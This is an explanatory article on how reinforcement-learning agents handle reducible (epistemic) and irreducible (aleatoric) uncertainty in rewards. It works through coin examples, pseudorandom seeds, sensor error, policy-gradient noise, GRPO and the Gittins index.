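# How reinforcement-learning agents represent and act on irreducible uncertainty in their training signals

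## Rewards, returns and the two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical scores for how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers have used it to train programs to play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to make language models better at mathematics and at giving answers that people like.

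An agent's rewards are often noisy. A good play in a card game can lose the hand, and two people can disagree about which of two answers is better. An agent in training faces two kinds of uncertainty about what an action will bring. More experience removes the uncertainty that comes from having seen too little, but the rest remains however much experience the agent collects. An agent that treated the two alike could keep studying a source of pure noise, or drop an option it had not tried often enough.

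### Learning from reward

At each step the agent is in some state (a board position, the pose of a robot arm, the conversation so far), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana et al., 2024) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \leq \gamma < 1$, and a distribution over starting states.

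What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one game, say), usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state, and the usual objective is to find the policy with the highest value. Two policies can have the same value but very different return distributions (the possible returns and their probabilities).

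*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser set-up, in which the environment produces an observation in response to the whole history of actions, and the designer defines the reward as a function of what the agent did and observed. This set-up shows something the standard version hides, which is that a scoring apparatus turns events in the world into the numbers the agent learns from, and that this apparatus can err.

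The agent starts without knowing the probabilities and has to learn from samples. One common scheme keeps an estimate $V$ of the value and, after each observed return, moves it part of the way towards that return:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(G - V)$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Training makes the actions that led to a return more probable if the return was higher than the agent has been getting, and less probable if it was lower. With either kind of method, one return is not enough to distinguish a good action from a lucky one, so training has to average over many trials, and over more of them when returns are noisier. The agent also has to explore, because it observes the results of only the actions it takes. A simple way to explore is to pick a random action with some small probability and otherwise pick the action that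 looks best.

*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023), a paper on training several agents together, points out that rewards usually matter only during training. Most policies run without rewards after that, so whatever they retain about noise in the rewards must be in their network's weights. Agents that have a memory and receive their rewards as inputs are the exception, because they can keep learning about a noisy option while they act.

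### Where randomness enters

The same action in the same state can earn different rewards on different occasions, for several unrelated reasons.

The outcome itself may be random. Lu and colleagues use the example of Tetris, in which the shape of each new piece is random, so even a player who knew the exact odds could not know which piece comes next.

Measurement error also adds uncertainty to rewards. A robot rewarded for its forward speed learns from a sensor reading that scatters around the true speed. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) counts measurement errors as a source of irreducible uncertainty, along with genuine chance and variables missing from the data.

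When developers train language models on mathematics or code, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong mark at random 5% of the time. A correct answer then earns 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, so the reward has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 even though the answer itself is fixed. A verifier can also make the same mistake every time, such as rejecting every correct answer written as a fraction. This makes the reward wrong without adding noise, so no estimate of the reward's spread will reveal the error.

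Human raters add randomness because they disagree with one another. If 70% of them prefer the first of two answers, the vote of a randomly chosen rater has a 70% chance of favoring that answer and a variance of 0.21, even if each rater would vote the same way every time. Developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, on many such votes and use its score as the reward, which reduces the disagreement to a single number.

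The last source is the agent's own exploration. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. An agent that picks at random on a tenth of steps, and otherwise takes the better action, will take the worse one about 5% of the time, so its rewards vary even though the environment is predictable. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts this randomness as irreducible, along with random rewards and random transitions between states, because it adds noise to the targets from which a value network learns. Lu and colleagues put it in a separate category, algorithmic uncertainty. Their classification seems better for judging a finished agent, because a developer can remove this randomness by switching exploration off but can't remove the randomness of the Tetris pieces.

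### Splitting the variance

Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome that would remain after unlimited data of the kind the agent receives. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as more arrives. The first definition specifies the kind of data because a better sensor could make some noise predictable, and statisticians dispute whether "irreducible" means anything without that qualification. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin for dice and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the pair to two old readings of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief.

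*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, as they would for the toss. A dictionary can settle the question about the word, but nothing comparable exists for the toss.

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, turns the distinction into arithmetic. Let $R$ be the reward and $\theta$ whatever the agent does not know about how the environment produces it. Then

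$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta])$$

To get the first term, suppose in turn that each possible $\theta$ were the true one, work out how much the reward would still vary, and average the results, weighting each by its probability. This is the irreducible part. The second term measures how far the average reward differs from one possible $\theta$ to another, and it vanishes once the agent has learned which $\theta$ is true. When the reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the formula becomes

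$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Sale and colleagues also read the terms as prediction errors. The total is the average squared error of the best available forecast. The irreducible part is the error that a forecaster who knew the true $p$ would still make, and the reducible part is the extra error from not knowing it. They worked on classification, where a network assigns labels to inputs such as images, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same split there. The split also applies to agents. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a proof that the variance of the returns a network predicts is the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part.

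### Two coins

Consider two coins, each of which pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The known coin is fair, and the agent knows that it is. The unknown coin has a heads probability $p$ that could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. (Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same pair.)

The agent's predictive distribution, its probabilities for the next outcome with both kinds of uncertainty combined, gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each for both coins. The reward therefore has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4 in both cases. All of this variance is irreducible for the known coin, but only part of it is for the unknown coin. There, the irreducible part is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the reducible part is the variance of $p$, which is 1/12, or a third of the total.

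If the agent tosses the unknown coin 98 times and sees 49 heads, Bayes' rule gives it a narrow belief centred on 1/2. The table shows the split between the two kinds of uncertainty for this case and, for contrast, for a run with 88 heads.

| Coin | Total variance of next reward | Irreducible | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unknown, before any toss | 0.25 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 |
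| Unknown, after 49 heads in 98 tosses | 0.25 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 |
| Unknown, after 88 heads in 98 tosses | 0.0979 | 0.0969 | 0.0010 |

The irreducible part rises from 0.1667 to 0.2475 in the third row because data can correct the agent's estimate of this uncertainty, even though data cannot remove the uncertainty itself. At the start, the agent had to allow for heavily biased coins, which are fairly predictable. After 49 heads in 98 tosses, it can almost rule those out, and the coins that remain plausible are close to fair, the least predictable kind. The run with 88 heads lowers the estimate instead.

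After $n$ tosses, the reducible share of the variance is $1/(n+3)$, so it starts at one third and falls to 1/101 after 98 tosses. This share is also the right learning rate for this coin, because Bayes' rule moves the agent's estimate of the mean exactly $1/(n+3)$ of the way towards the result of the next toss. A surprising result should change the estimate less when more of the variance comes from noise rather than from the agent's ignorance.

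Lee and colleagues built an agent around this ratio, based on theories about how brain chemicals regulate learning. It estimated the reducible part from ensemble disagreement, the spread among the outputs of several separately trained learners, and the irreducible part from a running average of squared prediction errors. They tested it on a choice among five noisy options whose payouts changed from time to time. Just after a change, the agent lost more reward than two standard methods, but by the end of each phase it outperformed both. It improved further when the researchers gave it the true variance of each option. The same uncertainty estimates also controlled how much the agent explored, so its performance cannot be attributed to the learning rate alone.

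The two coins look alike only for a single toss. Suppose an episode consists of ten tosses of the same coin, without discounting. The average return is 5 for either coin. For the known coin, the variance of the return is 2.5, and an agent gets ten heads about once in a thousand episodes. For the unknown coin, the variance is 10, and every return from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so ten heads comes up in one episode out of eleven. The variance is larger because the luck of separate tosses partly cancels, while the unknown $p$ affects all ten tosses in the same direction. Of the variance of 10, 1.67 is irreducible and 8.33 is reducible.

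In classification, researchers more often measure uncertainty with entropy than with variance. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable an outcome is. A single toss of the unknown coin carries one bit of uncertainty, of which about 0.72 is irreducible and 0.28 reducible. Sale and colleagues object that the entropy-based figure for reducible uncertainty changes when a belief of fixed width shifts along the scale from 0 to 1, although the agent knows no more or less than before. Reducible variance stays the same under such a shift, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it is not largest when every $p$ is equally likely. A coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails has a reducible variance of 1/4, three times that of the unknown coin, yet one toss would remove all of it. The size of the reducible part is therefore a poor guide to how many tosses it will take to remove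 it.

### Three questions about a trained agent

An ordinary value estimate trained on single tosses settles at 1/2 both for the known coin and for a large supply of unknown coins, each tossed once. A trained agent therefore cannot tell the two cases apart from this estimate alone, and if it does tell them apart, it must be relying on something else.

Does the agent represent the distinction internally? In the coin example, it does if some of its network's activity differs between a fair coin and an untested one when both lead to the same prediction.

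An agent's network might represent irreducible uncertainty without the agent using that information to choose actions. An agent may also avoid a noisy option without representing the noise, because unlucky outcomes early in training stopped it from sampling that option again.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of an agent's uncertainty matters in many decisions, because the agent can decline, wait, or act to find out more. They are responding to an argument Bayesians often make, that the source may not matter if the agent has to decide immediately. If an agent in training gets one toss per episode and never meets the same coin again, it loses nothing by confusing the two kinds of uncertainty. An agent that can toss again may gain by trying the unknown coin first.

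## What makes uncertainty irreducible

Hüllermeier and Waegeman repeat the example of a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. By the usual definition, her remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, or irreducible. But a colleague with more weather stations and a faster computer might put the chance at 90% for the same evening. If both forecasters are doing their job properly, whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the data and computing power the forecaster has.

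Some uncertainty may be impossible for any observer to remove. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, no earlier measurement can predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. But few rewards depend on events like this. Card shuffles, sensor jitter and raters' moods have causes that someone with more information could use to make better predictions. Whether an agent can do the same depends on what it observes, what its network can represent and compute, and which actions it may try.

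### Hidden seeds

Games and simulators usually get their randomness from a pseudo-random generator, a program that calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The sequence looks random, but anyone who knows the program and the seed can work out all of it.

A toy generator multiplies its current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. It gives the agent a reward of 1 if the result is 8 or more and 0 otherwise. The generator runs through all sixteen numbers and then repeats, so half of the rewards are 1. An agent without memory can do no better than predict 1/2, and the variance it faces stays at 1/4, as with a fair coin. With the same generator, an agent that remembers its last five rewards can learn to predict every later one, because each run of five rewards occurs at only one point in the cycle.

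Even with unlimited data, whether an agent can reduce its uncertainty can depend on its computing power. Cryptographers design generators whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. A longer memory would not help an agent predict that output, but an agent with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed until it found the one that fit. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, allow for this difference between agents by defining uncertainty through the predictions a learning method actually produces, instead of those an ideal reasoner would reach.

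An agent whose reward depends on a strong pseudorandom generator should behave as it would if radioactive decay determined the reward. The developer, however, can save the generator's seed and reuse it to compare two policies under the same random draws.

### Hidden states

A reward can also depend on part of the state that the agent cannot see. Suppose a machine is in good repair on a random half of days. It pays 1 with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on the others, and the agent may play once a day. Without a status light the reward has a variance of 0.25, and with one it has a variance of 0.09. No number of plays without the light would remove the other 0.16. (When people supply the rewards for a language model, the identity of the rater can be a hidden variable of this kind.)

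Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a purer case, which can be restated with coins. A learner watches any number of tosses of a fair coin, then has to predict a toss of a second coin, which has either two heads or two tails. Even a million tosses of the fair coin would not help, because they carry no information about the second coin. One toss of the second coin would show which kind it is. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which ways of gathering data are permitted. On this view there are at least three categories: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove.

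The boundary is gradual in practice. Young also analyses a noisy version in which a small fraction of the data comes from the informative source, and shows that the data the learner needs grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. This matters in reinforcement learning because an agent's policy determines its data. An agent that tries an option once every 10,000 steps on average has about a 90% chance of not having tried it after 1,000 steps. If it stops trying the option, its remaining ignorance about that option lasts as long as it keeps to that policy.

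In conversation, too, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which actions are permitted. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that could ask the user a follow-up question. Its uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but asking could reduce some of it. A developer who forbids questions makes that part irreducible as well, even though nothing about the user has changed.

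### Networks too small for the pattern

Suppose a reward depends on two lights, each on half the time and independently of the other. The agent earns 1 if exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. A linear model can only add up a weighted contribution from each light, so its best prediction is 1/2 for every combination, and its average squared error stays at 1/4 however much data it gets. A network with one hidden layer can learn the rule exactly.

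Kirchhof and colleagues describe two ways of classifying such an error. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model of the chosen type would still make, so all of the linear model's error counts as aleatoric. Others define it as what no model could predict from the same inputs. They can cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who observe that switching to a more powerful type of model can also reduce uncertainty.

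The linear model's error is irreducible for the agent, which cannot change its network, but reducible for the developer, who can train a bigger one. A developer can check whether a persistent error comes from noise by grouping the rewards by input. In the example, each combination of lights always gives the same reward, so the spread within each group is zero and the error must come from the network. The check only works if the same inputs recur, which may rarely happen in a large environment.

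### Noise and drift

When the odds of reward are fixed, the best learning rate falls towards zero as data accumulate. If the odds drift, old rewards become a less reliable guide to the current odds, and an agent that had almost stopped learning would keep an outdated estimate.

Suppose an option has given a reward of about 50 for weeks and today gives 70. The agent should barely change its estimate if this was noise, but change it a lot if the average reward has shifted. A single reward of 70 fits either explanation. Only the next few rewards can help distinguish them, because they would scatter around 50 if the 70 was noise and stay near 70 if the change is lasting.

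The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, gives the best learning rate in a simple case. Suppose the true average takes a random step with variance $q$ before each reward, the reward adds noise with variance $r$, and both are normally distributed. The learning rate then settles at

$$\alpha = \frac{M}{M + r}, \qquad M = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}$$

where $M$ is the variance of the agent's belief about the current average just before the reward arrives. If $q$ is a hundredth of $r$, the learning rate is about 0.095. If the two are equal, it is about 0.62.

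As long as there is any drift, $M$ never reaches zero, because each reward reduces the agent's uncertainty about the average and the next step of the drift increases it again. More frequent rewards would shrink $M$, but a longer history would not. The steps are random, and even an agent that knew today's average exactly could not know tomorrow's, so drift is not simply reducible uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues come close to doing so. They start from a theory in neuroscience that separates "expected uncertainty", the variability of outcomes within a known situation, from "unexpected uncertainty", the extra variability that a change of situation causes. They match these to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty respectively. The difficulty comes just after a change, if the members of an ensemble have all settled on the old average. They still agree, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is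 low. The prediction errors also become large, which raises the estimate of noise. Both effects lower the agent's learning rate when it should rise.

People seem to make the opposite mistake. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (*eLife*), Pulcu and Browning had 70 people choose repeatedly between two abstract shapes, in six blocks of 60 trials. Each choice brought a win and a loss of up to £1 each, and participants also saw what the other shape would have brought. Between blocks, the researchers independently varied the noise in the amounts and their volatility, meaning how much the underlying average changed. High noise and high volatility gave a similar range of amounts, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the amounts. The researchers estimated each person's learning rates in each block from their choices.

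An ideal observer, a Bayesian program that received the same amounts, used a higher learning rate when volatility was high and a lower one when noise was high. The participants also raised their learning rates with volatility (p < 0.001), but noise had no overall effect (p = 0.43). In blocks with low volatility, they used higher learning rates when there was more noise (p = 0.031), the opposite of what the ideal observer did.

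To find out why, Pulcu and Browning degraded the ideal observer in several ways. When they removed its ability to track changes in noise, its learning rate rose strongly with noise, which matched the participants poorly. The match improved when they instead made its estimates of noise and volatility coarser, by amounts fitted to each person's choices. The fitted observers had coarser estimates of noise than of volatility, and they tended to misclassify high noise as high volatility. When the researchers sorted the trials by the coarsened observer's estimate of the noise, participants' learning rates did fall with noise. This result partly reflects the fitting, which used the same choices.

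Pupil size gave a more independent check, since pupils tend to widen when people revise their beliefs. The coarsened program's noise estimates explained some variation in pupil size that the ideal observer's did not, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.04), so the explanation is less secure than the finding about learning rates. Earlier experiments found that people lower their learning rates for noise when the experimenter displays its level, or when real changes are far larger than the noise. This suggests that people can respond sensibly to noise once they know its level, but have difficulty estimating it.

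### Bad luck and bad measurement

Suppose a robot can take a safe route, which always earns 1, or a shortcut, for which the log shows a reward of 0 on half of the trips and 2.2 on the other half. The log would look the same whether the robot really falls on half of its shortcut trips, or every shortcut trip goes equally well and is worth 1.1 but a faulty sensor records 0 or 2.2 at random.

Avoiding the short cut lowers the logged reward by an average of 0.1 per trip. If the falls are real and do damage that the reward leaves out, caution may well be worthwhile. An agent that maximizes only the average logged reward would still take the short cut, but an owner who has to replace the robot might accept the lower reward. If the sensor is at fault, caution gives up the same 0.1 without protecting the robot.

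What helps with a faulty sensor is averaging. The readings have a standard deviation of 1.1, so the average of $n$ readings has a standard error of $1.1/\sqrt{n}$. It takes 484 trips to bring this down to 0.05, half the difference between the two routes. If the sensor is at fault, these trips do no harm, since each one is really worth 1.1. If the falls are real, the robot learns just as much about the average and falls about 242 times along the way. (Averaging would not help with a sensor that always read too high.)

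More logged rewards of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, but a second sensor can. Write each reading as the true outcome $U$ plus an error, and suppose that the errors of the two sensors are independent of $U$ and of each other. Then

$$R_1 = U + E_1, \quad R_2 = U + E_2, \quad \mathrm{Cov}(R_1, R_2) = \mathrm{Var}(U)$$

The covariance of two readings of the same trip therefore measures how much the outcome itself varies. If the falls are real and both sensors work, the readings always match and the covariance is 1.21, the full variance of the logged reward. If the trips all go equally well, the covariance is zero. An error that both sensors share would look like a real difference in outcomes.

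Sale and colleagues' decision to count measurement error as irreducible therefore fits a learner that gets one reading per event. But it also groups measurement error with real variation in outcomes, which an agent should treat differently. If developers penalise an agent for variable rewards without separating the two, the agent may learn to avoid whatever the sensors measure badly. For example, a robot whose speed sensor shakes more when it runs might learn to walk, even if running is safe.

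### The dispute over the two-way split

Some researchers go further and argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do not pick out two definite quantities at all. The case, put together from Bickford Smith and colleagues, Kirchhof and colleagues and Young, runs like this:

1. Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the rest.
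2. How much uncertainty data would remove depends on where the data come from, what the model can represent and how it learns. The definition mentions none of these.
3. The standard formulas use the learner's present beliefs, so at best they forecast what data would remove.
4. Researchers use several formulas under the same two names, and these can give opposite answers.
5. So a statement that some uncertainty is epistemic has no definite meaning until the speaker adds more.

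The hidden seed, the second coin and the two lights support the premise about data, models and learning. The unknown coin from the previous section illustrates the premise about forecasts. Before any toss, the formula gives an irreducible variance of 0.1667, but if the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave a variance of 0.25. Bickford Smith and colleagues found similar errors in the entropy version of the formula, even with simple models whose beliefs could be updated exactly.

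Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty can lead to opposite conclusions about the same learner. Kirchhof and colleagues discuss one that has narrowed the possibilities down to "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it depends on how many explanations remain. In practice, estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also often rise and fall together, which is a problem for the estimators regardless of the definitions.

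Young proves part of the argument. In the example of the second coin, the usual entropy formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, because someone who knew which coin it was would have no uncertainty left. The definition based on more training data counts none of it as epistemic, so no classification can satisfy both. In another example, there are two independent fair bits, one hidden and one to be predicted. At first the formula counts the uncertainty about the target as aleatoric, since knowing the hidden bit would not help. A sensor then reports whether the two bits are equal. The formula now counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic, even though the learner still cannot predict the target better than chance.

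These arguments succeed against the unqualified words. They do not show that the distinction is empty, because the missing information can be supplied, and Bickford Smith and colleagues supply it themselves. They fix a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering data. Uncertainty, written $h$, is then the loss the learner expects from the best action it can choose given its current predictions. With squared error as the loss, this is the variance, and with the usual loss for probability forecasts it is the entropy. The split becomes

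$$\text{reducible} = h_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{after unlimited further data}}]$$

and the expected value on the right is the irreducible part. Usually nobody can calculate it, so Bickford Smith and colleagues would rather estimate how much a limited amount of further data would help. For the unknown coin this is easy. Averaged over all the coins it might be, one toss removes a third of the reducible variance and ten tosses remove five sixths. An agent that has ten tosses left can use that figure directly.

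Engineers who assess structural safety have worked for some time with a relative distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatory if not. They find these labels useful within a model for showing where more data or a better model could help. They also warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, as with ten tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, and that a modeller who mislabels it may miss this dependence. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, keep both categories but stress that they mix. For example, the wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so those estimates carry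 uncertainty that more records would reduce.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's wording makes the label depend on what the modeller foresees, which seems too lenient. A developer who has forgotten that the seed is in a log file would call the reward aleatory, even though the log could remove the uncertainty. The available observations, the learning method and the permitted actions determine how much uncertainty would remain, and both developers and agents can misjudge that amount.

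It is usually fair to call a trained agent's uncertainty irreducible if the agent cannot reduce it with its own observations, network and permitted actions. For example, if the reward comes from a strong pseudorandom generator whose seed is hidden from the agent, the agent can do no better than treat the reward as random, even though its developer could look up the answer.

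## What maximising expected return implies about noise

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral, so it is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Irreducible noise in a reward mostly just slows its learning. The amount of noise affects the agent's choices only in special circumstances, such as when a bad result limits what the agent can do next. Reducible uncertainty is different, because an agent that can learn within an episode earns more by seeking out some of this uncertainty.

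### Noise in the policy gradient

Suppose each episode consists of one choice. The policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the action's average reward is $r(a)$. The gradient of the expected reward $J$, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to raise $J$ fastest, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\big]$$

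An agent can estimate the right-hand side by trying actions. After each one, it multiplies the reward by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)$, the change in weights that makes that action more probable. Now add noise $\eta$ whose average is zero whichever action the agent takes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(a)+\eta)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = \nabla J + \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid a]\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\big] = \nabla J$$

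The expected update is the same as before, even if one action is much noisier than another, because only the mean of the noise enters the formula. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *On Training in Imagination* for episodes of many steps, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at each step. They also show that the noise increases the variance of the update by at most an amount proportional to $\sigma^2/K$, where $K$ is the number of episodes averaged.

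The robot that chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a shortcut that earns 0 or 2.2 shows how much noise can slow learning. Suppose the policy takes each route half the time, a single weight sets the log-odds of the shortcut, and the robot subtracts the average reward of 1.05 before each update. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) proves this and shows that a badly chosen constant inflates the variance, roughly in proportion to the square of its size. If the shortcut always paid its average of 1.1, every trip by either route would move the weight 0.025 towards the shortcut. With the real rewards, a shortcut trip moves it by +0.575 or −0.525. The average update is still 0.025, but it takes 968 trips, counting both routes, to bring the standard error down to half that average.

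Developers sometimes accept such noise deliberately. *ReDit* (2025) proposes adding random noise to the rewards of language models to improve training. In its analysis, the noise likewise adds a term to the gradient with a mean of zero and a positive variance. Timor and colleagues ask whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy a few accurate rewards or many noisy ones. They conclude that the developer should buy the cheapest if part of the noise variance is irreducible at any price and the rest is inversely proportional to the price. For example, suppose the rewards for one episode have a noise variance of 2 if they cost 1, and 1.25 if they cost 4. A budget of 100 buys 100 cheap episodes, whose average has a noise variance of 0.02, or 25 expensive ones, whose average has a noise variance of 0.05. This calculation leaves out the cost of generating the extra episodes.

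The expected update therefore does not train the network to record how widely rewards vary. The same is true for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that such a model need only produce the right value updates, and can otherwise be wrong about the environment. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that matching values in this way guarantees optimal plans only for risk-neutral agents. A network might still record the spread for some other reason. The derivation also covers only the average update, and bad luck in a single noisy training run can leave an agent risk-averse.

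Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers use to train language models, also departs from the plain gradient. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Prompts with widely varying rewards therefore contribute smaller updates, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains. If noise doubles the standard deviation on one prompt, the updates from that prompt are half as large. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that in large groups the update for a given prompt still has the right direction, with an error inversely proportional to group size. So the noise changes how much each prompt counts in training, but it doesn't teach the model to prefer less noisy answers. As *RAGEN-2* (2026) points out, dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies any noise on prompts whose rewards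 hardly vary. The variant Dr.GRPO drops the division.

### Errors that depend on the action

The argument fails if the average error differs between actions. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 0.2 too low on the shortcut, on average. The shortcut then seems to earn 0.9, and the expected update changes from +0.025 to −0.025. More trips only make the robot more reliably wrong. Timor and colleagues prove the general version. If $b$ is the average error for each state and action, and $B$ is the total error the policy can expect over an episode, the mean squared error of the update is

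$$\frac{\text{variance of one episode's update}}{K} + \|\nabla B\|^2$$

More episodes shrink the first term and leave the second alone.

An error that adds the same amount to the reward for every action does not change the best policy when all episodes have the same length, but it can if the agent can influence when an episode ends. For example, if a faulty counter adds 0.1 to the reward at every step, the agent receives an extra 0.1 for each step it prolongs the episode.

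### Two choices instead of one

Despite noise invariance, an expectation maximiser needs to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty once it can use an early result to make a later choice.

The agent again faces the known, fair coin and the unknown coin, each of which pays 1 on heads. It now makes two choices per episode, and each time it can toss either coin or take a sure payment of 1/2.

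If the agent starts with the known coin, it expects 1/2 from the toss. It learns nothing from the result, so it also expects 1/2 from the second choice, whatever it picks, for a total of 1.

The unknown coin also pays 1/2 on average on the first toss. If it lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the expected payoff of another toss to 2/3, and the agent should toss it again. If it lands tails, the expected payoff falls to 1/3, and the agent should take the sure payment. Each case has probability 1/2, so starting with the unknown coin is worth

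$$\frac12 + \left(\frac12\cdot\frac23 + \frac12\cdot\frac12\right) = \frac{13}{12}$$

The extra 1/12 is the value of information, which the agent gains because the first result can improve its second choice. It can't come from a taste for risk, since the agent is risk-neutral and the coins differ only in how much of the uncertainty it can remove by learning.

In this problem the value of information equals the reducible variance, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. For any coin whose expected heads probability is 1/2, a head raises the estimate by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$ and occurs with probability 1/2.

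| First choice | Reducible variance | Value of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Known coin | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown coin after 49 heads in 98 tosses | 0.0025 | 1.0025 |
| Unknown coin, untested | 0.0833 | 1.0833 |
| Coin with two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The exact match holds only in this set-up, which has two choices and a sure payment equal to the coin's average. In any set-up, the gain disappears if the agent can't remember the first result.

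Here, unlike before, noise also lowers the best return any policy can reach. Suppose the agent misreads a toss of the unknown coin 20% of the time but still receives the true payment. A reading of heads then raises its estimate only to 0.6, and the value of information falls from 1/12 to 1/20, although the training updates are still unbiased.

A Bayes-optimal agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected return under them. Such an agent tries the unknown coin first. A developer could reward the same behaviour without mentioning uncertainty, by training an agent with memory on many episodes, each with a fresh unknown coin. Experiments are needed to determine how closely trained networks approach the Bayes-optimal policy.

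### The Gittins index

Problems like this, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, are called bandits. In principle, a Bayesian agent can solve one exactly by treating its current beliefs as the state and working backwards from the end, but the calculation is usually too large to carry out (*Learning the distribution with largest mean*, 2017). In 1979 the statistician John Gittins showed that one important class of bandits has a much simpler solution.

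Gittins's method gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains this number through a choice between continuing with an uncertain option and stopping to take a guaranteed payment. The index is the payment at which both are equally good.

Suppose the agent has two choices left and can either toss the unknown coin or take a sure payment $\lambda$ each time. Taking the payment twice gives $2\lambda$. Tossing first, then tossing again after heads or taking the payment after tails, gives an expected $1/2 + (1/2)(2/3) + \lambda/2$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 5/9$, so the agent should prefer the coin to any sure payment below about 0.556. The known coin's index is always 1/2, because tossing it never changes the agent's beliefs.

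An agent should give up more immediate reward for information when it has more time to use what it learns. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) gives an equivalent definition of the index, as the highest average reward per play that any stopping rule can get from the option. If the agent plays indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, tossing the unknown coin until the first tails earns about 0.677 per toss, with rewards and tosses both discounted, so the index is at least that. The agent should therefore choose the coin over a sure 0.65 per step, even though it expects a reward of only 0.5 from the next toss. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the index as combining an option's expected payoff with the value of the information from trying it.

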